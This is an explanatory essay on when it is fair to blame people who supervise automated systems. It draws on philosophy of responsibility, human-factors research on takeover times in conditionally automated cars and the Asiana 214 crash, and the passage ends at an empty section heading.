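# When Is It Fair to Blame the Person Supervising an Automated System?

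## What it takes to deserve blame, and what supervisors of automation do

A supervisor of automation monitors a system that does a task by itself and must step in when it fails. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself, airline pilots while the autopilot flies, and many people whose job is to watch over an AI system. When such a system fails and somebody gets hurt, people tend to blame the supervisor, who was there and apparently could have prevented the harm. Whether the supervisor deserves the blame depends on what they could do and know, and automation changes both.

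Suppose a woman works nights in the control room of a container port, where driverless carriers move containers between the cranes and the stacks. She watches them on several screens and has a stop button. For three hours nothing goes wrong. Then a carrier's sensors miss a mechanic who has walked into its lane, and it hits him four seconds after it should have braked. She spends two of those seconds looking at another screen and one working out what she is seeing, and she presses the button too late. The mechanic loses a leg. The button worked, the lane was on one of her screens, and her contract required her to stop any carrier that endangered a person.

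### Watching a machine do the work

Her job may be harder in some ways than driving a carrier, although it looks easier. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about process plants, that jobs of this kind are in some ways harder than the ones they replace. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. That usually means monitoring the system and, when it goes wrong, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

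Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cited comparisons in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices made it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may be a novice again, and will probably have to take over when something unusual is happening, which is a bad time for a novice. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they took the controls, to get a feel for the state of the process. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

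Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings steady until the fault is too large to correct. And the company bought the computer because it decides faster, and on more information, than a person does, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

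So the operator stays on to handle rare failures, but because they are rare, the operator loses the practice and engagement needed to handle them. Better automation makes this worse. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in training. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive, with no reliance on a person. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. By that standard, something was wrong with the port before the night shift began.

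The paper argues from other people's studies, and the half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching displays on which almost nothing happens. Experiments would be needed to show how far the limit applies to a busy road, where something is always moving. The general problem has outlasted the technology of 1983, though. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

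### Partial and conditional automation

The standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At two of these levels, the driver is a supervisor, but in clearly different ways.

Partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, judge when it is appropriate to use the system, and take over all the driving immediately when necessary. Conditional automation (Level 3) does all the driving while it is on. It lets the driver stop watching but may ask them to take over. In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver then becomes a "fallback-ready user". An early summary sheet, SAE International's *Automated driving*, defines the request to intervene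 as a notification that the person should "promptly" begin or resume driving, but doesn't specify how many seconds that allows.

Bainbridge's two problems affect the two kinds of driver differently. Under partial automation, the driver has to spend hours on the sort of watching that she thought people could not sustain. Conditional automation frees the driver from watching, but the driver then has to take over in a traffic situation they have not been following.

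SAE International assigns these roles according to how engineers designed the system, regardless of what the person at the wheel does. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is a sensible way to write a standard because it settles who has the job, but the levels are not evidence that people are able to do it.

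### The control condition and the epistemic condition

The typical case of blame in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame is resentment and a verbal rebuke from someone who has been wronged, but blame can also take the form of beliefs, expectations and sanctions. Asking whether a person deserves blame means looking back at what they did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly everyone who writes about what a blamed person must have known treats blame as a fitting response to past conduct, rather than as a way to get good results. Dismissing the port operator might make her colleagues more alert, which could be a reason to dismiss her but would not show that she deserved it.

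Philosophers usually set two conditions for deserving blame. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what they did or failed to do. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, the facts that made their conduct wrong or dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents the usual view, that each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient.

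The legal philosopher Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the need for both control and knowledge with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. If a child came running down the hall and sent the guest stumbling into it, the guest lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened, the guest could not have known it was there. In both cases the guest helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it.

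According to one leading theory, control is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act on them. Whatever the right theory is, being physically able to press a button is not enough control for blame. The port operator could move her hand all night, but whether she had enough control depends on whether she could have recognised a reason to press the button and pressed it within four seconds.

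The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four kinds of awareness that the epistemic condition may require: awareness of what one is doing, of its moral significance, of its possible consequences, and of the alternatives. For two seconds the port operator did not know that any carrier needed stopping, so she did not know that she was failing to stop a dangerous one. She did know generally that carriers could injure people. Some philosophers think this general belief is enough to make a person responsible for the particular harm that follows, while others require the person to have foreseen a harm of exactly that kind.

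Philosophers disagree more deeply over whether the knowledge has to be in the person's mind at the time. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that nobody is directly to blame for an act unless they consciously believed, while doing it, that it was wrong. On their view, a person can be blamed for a lapse only through tracing, which bases the blame on an earlier choice that led to the lapse. Critics give the example of a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy but forgets it and serves the wrong food. Most people would blame her, even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy at the time. Other philosophers go further and require only that the person could and should have become aware of the danger. This allows blame for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care while unaware of the risk. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not excuse people when it is their own fault,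 and they call this culpable ignorance.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the control condition and the epistemic condition are two separate conditions. The orthodox position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* attributes to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, treats them as separate. Alfred Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin with Samuel Rickless make the epistemic condition part of the control condition. A good intuition supports their view. The control that matters for blame seems to include being able to do the right thing for the right reason, and someone who is unaware of the reason cannot do that. A few philosophers, including Holly Smith, deny that there is a distinctive epistemic condition.

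Whether knowledge is part of control or a separate condition affects how we judge a supervisor of automation. If the two are separate, we can say that the port operator had control for all four seconds, since her button worked, and then ask what she knew. If control includes knowledge, the seconds start to count only when she could have noticed the carrier, and an employer who points to a working button has shown very little about control. The final verdict on her may well be the same either way, but people who speak of "having control" of an automated system often mean only having a working button, so the dispute is a reason to ask them whether they also mean knowledge.

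### Blame, cause, liability and role

The word "responsible" makes all this harder to discuss because it has several meanings. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that it was his duty. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Shifting between these meanings does little harm in the captain's case, because he was plainly at fault as well. It does much more harm when discussing supervisors, who can be responsible in any of these senses without being at fault.

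Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that many duties cover outcomes as well as efforts. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for bringing the ship and its people safely to their destination, and trying is not enough to fulfil that duty. A person with such a duty can fail in it despite doing everything anyone could. It was the port operator's job to stop the carrier, which explains why people turn to her for an account, but saying so does not yet accuse her of anything.

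Legal liability and moral blame can each exist without the other. Duff mentions a British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing, or having any reasonable way of knowing, that they are doing so. He thinks it unjust to convict people on facts they were ignorant of through no fault of their own, but the law allows it. Conversely, a guest who carelessly breaks a vase is morally to blame but not guilty of criminal damage, for which English law requires at least recklessness. So neither a conviction nor an acquittal settles whether an operator deserved moral blame.

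Much of what is known about failures of automation comes from accident investigators' reports. In the United States, under its 2022 rules, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines one or more "probable causes" of an accident and recommends ways to prevent future ones. Under the same rules, its investigations are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Federal law also bars the use of any part of a Board accident report in a suit for damages, as stated in the definitions in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, international air investigations under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, likewise have nothing to do with apportioning blame or liability.

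When investigators name an operator's failure to monitor as a probable cause, they mean that the failure contributed to the accident. Perhaps hardly anyone in the operator's position would have monitored better, yet newspapers quote probable causes as if they were verdicts.

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* partly explains why people so readily confuse cause, moral fault and legal liability. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the same person caused the harm, is morally at fault and is legally liable. When a highly autonomous robot causes harm, there may be no one to blame, because the robot lacks the capacities that blame requires and its makers may have been unable to foresee what it would do. People who have suffered harm look for a culprit anyway, and Danaher cites psychological and ethnographic evidence that the wish to punish wrongdoers is deep-seated. He does not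 see this problem with remote-controlled machines, because the human controller can be blamed. The supervisor of automation falls somewhere between these cases. People looking for a culprit can blame the supervisor, and may do so even when the supervisor had little more control than a bystander.

### Excuses, degrees and shared blame

You can call a person to account without yet blaming them. Duff's example is a driver who admits to having run into your parked car. You would expect an explanation, and you could fairly resent a shrug, but you would hold off on blame until you had heard it. The driver might offer a justification, saying that steering into your car was the right thing to do because it was the only way to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. Or the driver might offer an excuse, admitting that hitting your car was not the right thing to do but explaining that the steering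 failed without warning on a well-maintained car. Either answer can fail. Swerving to avoid a snail would not justify the damage, and a steering failure is a poor excuse from someone who never had the car checked.

Supervisors of automation mostly offer excuses. The port operator can say that she had too little time or no reason to look at that screen, but not that it was good to let the carrier run on. A supervisor who left one hazard alone to deal with a worse one would have a justification.

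Blame comes in degrees, as control and knowledge do. An operator with ten seconds to react and an unobstructed view deserves more blame for the same omission than one with four seconds and eight screens to monitor. An excuse can therefore reduce blame without eliminating it, so it is a mistake to argue only about whether an operator is guilty or innocent.

Blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming the manufacturer does not automatically reduce the operator's blame. If two people independently put a lethal dose of poison in the same well, each is fully to blame. Accidents with supervised automation are usually less simple, because they happen only when the machine goes wrong and the person misses it. Philosophers dispute whether each party is then responsible for somewhat less of the outcome. Even so, the company's wrongdoing does not reduce the operator's blame just because it is worse than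 hers. It does so if it limited what she could do or know, for example because the company left her too little time or misinformed her. Compensation is different, because the payments to a victim have to add up to the loss.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is also hard to find out who did what, which is known as the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and the operators' own conduct all played a part. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had no bearing on patient safety, and tended to ignore them, so the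 operator failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. It is hard to assign responsibility to one person in such a case because the evidence is hard to establish and the contributions are hard to separate, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody was to blame.

### Scapegoating

Scapegoating means blaming someone who does not deserve it, or blaming them more than they deserve, in a way that spares others. If an operator drank on shift and the company was also at fault but got away with it, the company's escape may be unjust, but it does not by itself make the operator a scapegoat. We need to know roughly what the operator deserved before we can call them one, so the control and epistemic conditions come first.

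In *Guilt, blame, and oppression*, the philosopher Edell (2022) surveyed religious, anthropological and psychological accounts of scapegoating and found five common elements: the shifting of blame, the absolution of guilt, the exile of the victim, a credible target, and some obscurity about what is going on. Her own theory is deliberately narrower than an account of unwarranted blame in general. It concerns oppressed groups, who are blamed in place of the systems that harm them and the people who benefit. A single employee in a control room is a different kind of victim, but two of her observations still apply. People pick targets whose guilt others will readily believe, and the last person who could have pressed the button is a very believable target. Scapegoating also does not require bad faith, since those who take part are often convinced that the victim is guilty, and an institution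 can escape responsibility without anyone in it feeling that it was guilty.

For any particular accident, then, sincerity does little to settle whether blame is fair. That depends on how much time the person had, what they could know about the hazard and the machine, what they had chosen earlier when there was no hurry, and who shaped the situation they were in.

In the port case, four seconds is a short time, and the operator had even less if the mechanic was visible for only the last two. If her employer had told her that the carriers never miss a pedestrian, she would have had less reason to keep scanning the lanes. If she had switched off an audible warning at midnight because it annoyed her, that decision would matter much more than the four seconds. If the managers had doubled the number of screens per operator a month earlier, against their safety staff's advice, blaming her alone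 would let them avoid blame, and it would be scapegoating if it also gave her more blame than her conduct deserved.

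## Takeover requests in automated cars: are a few seconds enough for control?

Unlike the port operator, who had to keep watching, the driver of a conditionally automated car may stop. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it sounds a takeover request, a signal for the driver to start driving again. Suppose a man is reading a message on his phone while his car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. Two crashed cars block his lane. The request sounds seven seconds before his car would hit them, when they are 233 metres away. He drops the phone, grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane two and a half seconds after the request, hitting a motorcyclist he had not seen.

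In those seconds he had to notice the request, look up, and work out how far away the obstacle was, whether the next lane was free, and how fast anyone behind was coming. Then he had to choose between braking and steering, and get his hands and feet to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence. Researchers can time most of it, because cameras record when the driver's eyes return to the road and sensors record when the hands return to the wheel. They commonly stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. No sensor records when the driver understands the traffic, and a driver can turn the wheel before understanding it.

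### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international regulation for these cars, sets no minimum time budget. It covers cars that keep to their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. The takeover request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. If an event is foreseeable, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough that it could still stop by itself before getting there. It must make the request for an unexpected event on detection, however late that is.

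If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the regulation requires the car to bring itself to a stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop, but it may begin at once after a severe fault. During the wait it keeps driving, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. The rule does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning before a hazard.

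A car that followed these rules should have dealt with the two crashed cars on its own. Stopping from 120 km/h within 233 metres takes braking of about 2.4 metres per second squared, less than half the regulation's threshold for an emergency manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary. Simulator experiments, by contrast, generally calculate the time budget as if the car would keep its speed until it hit the obstacle, so their results are most informative about cars that have broken down or fall short of the rules.

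This affects whom we can blame. If a driver ignores a request and the car crashes, a car approved under this regulation must usually have failed too, because it should have stopped. A driver who responds badly can crash without the car having failed, because steering, or braking while holding the wheel, normally switches the system off. The car may delay this during an emergency manoeuvre, and it must leave on separate safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. If the man's car complied with the rules, he would have been better off continuing to read, because the car should then have stopped by itself.

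The car must also check that the driver is available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. When a takeover request starts, the car must turn off any film on its own screens, though it can't turn off one on the driver's phone. These checks can show that the driver is awake, but not that he knows about a motorcyclist nearby.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, says it wants no responsibility to pass to the user while the system is driving. That principle is sensible for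 the hours before a takeover request, but its implications are less clear for the seconds afterwards, when the system is still driving and the user is supposed to be getting ready to take over.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much these averages varied between conditions, not how much individual drivers differed.

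Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People who had already been through one takeover were about a second faster the next time. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the overall averages understate how long a first takeover takes. Age made no clear difference. The averages also exclude participants who never reacted.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in ones with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by borrowing a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. A driver who has plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. In one experiment, where the request was a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds on average, but this doesn't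 show that they were incapable of taking over in five.

The same goes for a much-quoted result by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Claims Journal, 2017). The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing urgent was happening, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Eriksson and Stanton rightly concluded that designers should plan for the whole range, not just the average. But the experiments with urgent takeovers are better evidence for judging blame, because the people in them had a reason to hurry.

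In two simulator studies of urgent takeovers, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the car asked drivers to take over seven seconds before a collision, but only 30 to 60 seconds after the automated driving began. Someone who has been reading for half an hour may well be slower to take over than these drivers were.

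Drivers seem to take over faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an average time of about 1.14 seconds. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) reports on 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, in a car that seemed to drive itself. They got faster over repeated rides.

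One reason for the speed may be that people in real cars keep watching the road when they don't have to. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden human drove. The assessors generally kept monitoring the traffic even though they were free to look away, and they wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over. But they were experts thinking aloud on short drives, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a commuter would do after more than a year with the car.

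### Fast responses and good ones

The man who hit the motorcyclist responded faster than average. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers also responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering hard, when the time budget was short or their minds were busy. In an early simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, at 120 km/h, drivers with a five-second budget responded after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds responded after 2.89. Even with seven seconds, drivers had low awareness of the situation. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) likewise found that earlier requests led to safer responses to conflicts.

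Drivers also take much longer to get their eyes back on the road than their hands back on the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road work in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to looking at the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. They may well have known enough to drive safely before that, but the delay suggests that drivers are still catching up long after they have taken over.

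A driver needs time to carry out a manoeuvre as well as time to respond to the takeover request. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that experimenters had recommended, which ran from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended budgets left another 6.00 seconds for the manoeuvre. A longer budget is not always better, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long a particular driver will take and add a margin, but they grant that nobody has worked out how large the margin should be.

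Records from everyday driving also show danger growing after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those, the car came nearer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before, measured by how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. These cars had partial automation, so their drivers should have been watching all along, and usually no request had sounded. Some of the added danger arises because a car keeps closing the gap until the brakes have had time to work. Still, an investigator who looks only at when the driver took over will often miss the most dangerous seconds.

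### How many drivers would be too late

Whether drivers take over in time depends heavily on what counts as "in time". In a simulator experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic at 120 km/h had seven seconds to take over. They took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond (standard deviation 1.24 seconds).

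Takeover times are skewed: most people respond within a few seconds and a few take much longer. Suppose, then, that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Its two parameters follow from the mean and the standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.24 / 3.66)²) = 0.109, so σ = 0.330

μ = ln(3.66) − 0.109 / 2 = 1.243

The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is the area under a standard normal curve above (ln t − μ) / σ. For seven seconds, this value is 2.13, so about 1.7 percent of drivers take longer. A normal curve fitted to the same mean and standard deviation without accounting for the skew would give 0.35 percent, missing most of the late drivers.

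However, a driver who first touches the brake after 6.9 seconds will crash. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stops a car from 120 km/h in about 69 metres, a distance the car would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. A driver given seven seconds' warning must therefore be braking hard by 4.9 seconds. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds left after their first action to keep collisions below a rate the experimenters had set in advance, which gives a stricter deadline of three seconds.

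| Deadline for the first action | What happens then | Share of drivers who miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 seconds | The car reaches the obstacle | 1.7% |
| 4.9 seconds | Hard braking can no longer stop the car in time | 15% |
| 3.0 seconds | Less than four seconds remain for the manoeuvre | 67% |

Many drivers who miss the last deadline would still steer around the obstacle without trouble. The upper end of the distribution is also guesswork, because nobody in an experiment with a seven-second budget can take over in time after eight seconds. We can't use the same curve for a ten-second budget, because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time.

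The 15 percent figure could mean that 15 drivers in 100 are always too slow, that every driver is too slow on 15 occasions in 100, or something in between. In the first case, a driver who brakes too late may have been unable to do better, whereas in the second he can usually brake in time and was unlucky. An average and a standard deviation don't show which is true. The figure doesn't excuse a late driver by itself, since he may have been late because he chose to finish typing a sentence. The fact that 85 percent would have been in time shows that people can do the task, but not that this driver could have.

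The figure is much more informative for the manufacturer, which can predict before selling any cars that drivers will brake too late after about 15,000 of every 100,000 requests like this one.

### Whether a rushed takeover is control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has the control that blame requires if the mechanism that actually produced the action is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process in the person that led to the action, such as deliberation, habit or panic. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises this theory of control as reasons-responsiveness and applies it to automated systems.

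Moderate responsiveness requires a mechanism that recognises reasons in a regular, understandable pattern and can react to them. Fischer and Ravizza set a much weaker requirement for reacting than for recognising. The same mechanism only has to act on a good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation. In their view, a mechanism that can act on one such reason can act on any. The theory does not count people as responsible if their mechanism fails these tests, for instance because of a brain lesion, a powerful drug given to them secretly, or a phobia.

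The man who swerved did recognise one reason, the crashed cars. But he turned the wheel before he had looked at the next lane, so he would have turned it even if a coach full of children had been there. A process that registers one reason but misses the others doesn't recognise reasons in a regular pattern, and is closer to a reflex.

A critic could describe the mechanism that produced the swerve more broadly, as the man's ordinary way of driving, in which he normally notices motorcyclists. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling one mechanism from another, so their theory doesn't settle which description is right. The narrow description seems better, though, because they insist on the mechanism that actually operated. Ordinary driving includes looking before changing lanes, and the man didn't have time to look in two and a half seconds.

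The mechanism must also be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their actions have effects in the world and that others may fairly react to them for those actions, and they base both views on their evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He knows that the coin is random, so he can't blame it afterwards. A driver who turns on the automation knowing that it may hand back control at short notice is a bit like him. But most people have never made an urgent takeover, and being told to respond "promptly" gives them little evidence of how they will behave in one. If a driver has practised urgent takeovers and knows that he tends to swerve, the swerve is much more plausibly his own.

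Fischer and Ravizza have another example that fits drivers who react too late. A man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. They conclude that he is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have saved it. Similarly, a driver who ignores a takeover request when it is too late to avoid the crash may deserve blame for ignoring it, but not for failing to prevent the crash, unless he was to blame earlier for being in that position.

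### Ordinary drivers brake in a second or two

It may seem too generous to say that seven seconds can be too few for someone in an automated car. Drivers of ordinary cars routinely have to brake within a second or two when the car in front stops, and if they fail, we blame them, usually rightly. Research gives this objection some support. Wang and Zhou cite reviews which concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in ordinary driving, and the average takeover times in the meta-analysis are not much longer than ordinary braking times.

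But an ordinary driver with one second to react already has her hands on the wheel and her foot near the brake. She knows that the van behind is too close and that there was a motorcyclist in the mirror a moment ago, so she only has to respond to what has changed. The supervisor has to use his seven seconds to get his hands and feet into position and find out what the traffic around him is doing.

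An ordinary driver also has some say in how much time she gets to react. If she leaves a two-second gap to the car ahead, she has more or less chosen that time herself, and when we blame her for hitting the car, we are often blaming her for the gap. In an automated car, the system chooses both the gap and the moment of the takeover request. We don't blame an ordinary driver either when she had no chance to avoid a collision, for example because a child ran out from behind a parked van a few metres ahead.

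The reply does not excuse every driver. In a slow traffic jam, where the driver only has to brake in lane, he needs to work out little about the situation around him, and seven seconds is ample. The reply is also a weak excuse for a driver who kept watching, as the Dutch assessors did, and saw the hazard coming before the request. We can judge him in nearly the same way as an ordinary driver, because he is in nearly the same position.

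### A fair opportunity

David Brink and Dana Nelkin offer a rival account in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). They hold that people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. To have that opportunity, a person must be competent, meaning able to recognise reasons and guide their conduct by them. Their situation must also leave them enough room to use that competence, unlike, for example, having a gun held to their head. Brink and Nelkin model this on the excuses in criminal law, where insanity affects a person's competence and duress affects their situation.

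Brink and Nelkin's view treats the short time budget in a takeover as part of the driver's situation, which seems right. He may be fully competent but have too little time to use his competence. Fischer and Ravizza have to include the shortage of time in their description of the mechanism behind his action, which is why so much depended on whether to call it a panicked swerve or ordinary driving. On Brink and Nelkin's view, we can skip that dispute and ask what anyone could fairly demand of him in seven seconds, given that the car had allowed him to read.

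The two accounts can also reach different verdicts. Another driver might look up after a second and a half, see the crashed cars, understand that he must brake, and freeze for four seconds before his foot moves. He recognised the reason to brake, so the verdict depends on whether he could react to it. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the same mechanism would have reacted to some good reason in some possible situation. If he would have moved his foot had his daughter screamed from the back seat, he passes their test and is open to blame.

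Alfred Mele has objected to this part of the theory with the example of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. The theory implies that his mechanism can react to a reason, and so he would be to blame for missing the wedding, which seems harsh. Brink and Nelkin, who also think that Fischer and Ravizza ask too little here, require a real capacity to act on the reasons one sees, not just a remote possibility of doing so. On their view, the frozen driver has a good excuse unless he could have pulled himself together in the time he had. That seems the better verdict, since most people who freeze don't choose to.

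The weakness of the fair-opportunity view is that it doesn't say how much opportunity is fair. Seven seconds may be fair for braking in lane but unfair for changing lanes in heavy traffic. Fischer and Ravizza could reasonably object that the view relies on the word "fair" where it needs a theory of control. Takeover experiments can fill some of this gap by showing what people manage under given conditions. But somebody still has to decide whether a manufacturer may hand a task that 15 percent of sober, willing drivers would fail to a driver it has told to relax. If it may not, a driver who looked up at once and braked half a second too late has an excuse. A driver who heard the request but spent three of the same seven seconds finishing a message has a much weaker one.

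## Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who did not know what the aircraft was doing

On 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 were approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777 when its autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, stopped controlling the speed. Unlike a driver who hears a takeover request, they heard no warning that this was about to happen. The word HOLD appeared in green on the cockpit displays, but none of the three pilots present noticed it. The aircraft slowed and struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

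### The approach to San Francisco

The pilot at the controls was a captain who was learning to fly the 777. He had 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 in this type, according to Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014). The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the 777 and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them.

The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent himself, which he had never done in a 777 outside a simulator. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reported that he told investigators he had been "very concerned" but didn't think he could refuse a visual approach, because other pilots were accepting them.

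The aircraft was soon too high. A controller asked the crew to fly at 180 knots until they were five nautical miles out. When the trainee set that speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, which cut the descent rate to 300 feet a minute. At 5.4 miles the aircraft was at 2,250 feet, 450 feet above the published minimum for that point. Boeing test pilots who later tried the approach from there in a simulator could not stabilise it by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed.

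The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the trainee had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, wanting to descend faster, he chose a mode called "flight level change speed", in which the automation takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

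Pulling the thrust levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD. In this mode, the autothrottle does not control speed, and thrust stays wherever the pilot leaves the levers. Cox, who investigated the crash for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed the mode so that pilots could adjust thrust without switching the autothrottle off. Cox stresses that the automation worked exactly as designed. The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft sank from 1,500 feet to 86 and slowed from 169 knots to 109.

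At 500 feet, the aircraft was only slightly above the right path, and its speed was 137 knots, exactly on target but still falling. It was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 was right, and its engines were turning at 24 percent of full speed instead of about 56. Asiana's rules required a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, but the crew continued the approach.

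At 219 feet, four red lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was well below the proper path. The instructor said, "It's low." The trainee apparently thought he meant the height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, 28 seconds after the speed first dropped below its target. That left too little time for the engines to build up thrust.

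### What the pilots believed and what the board found

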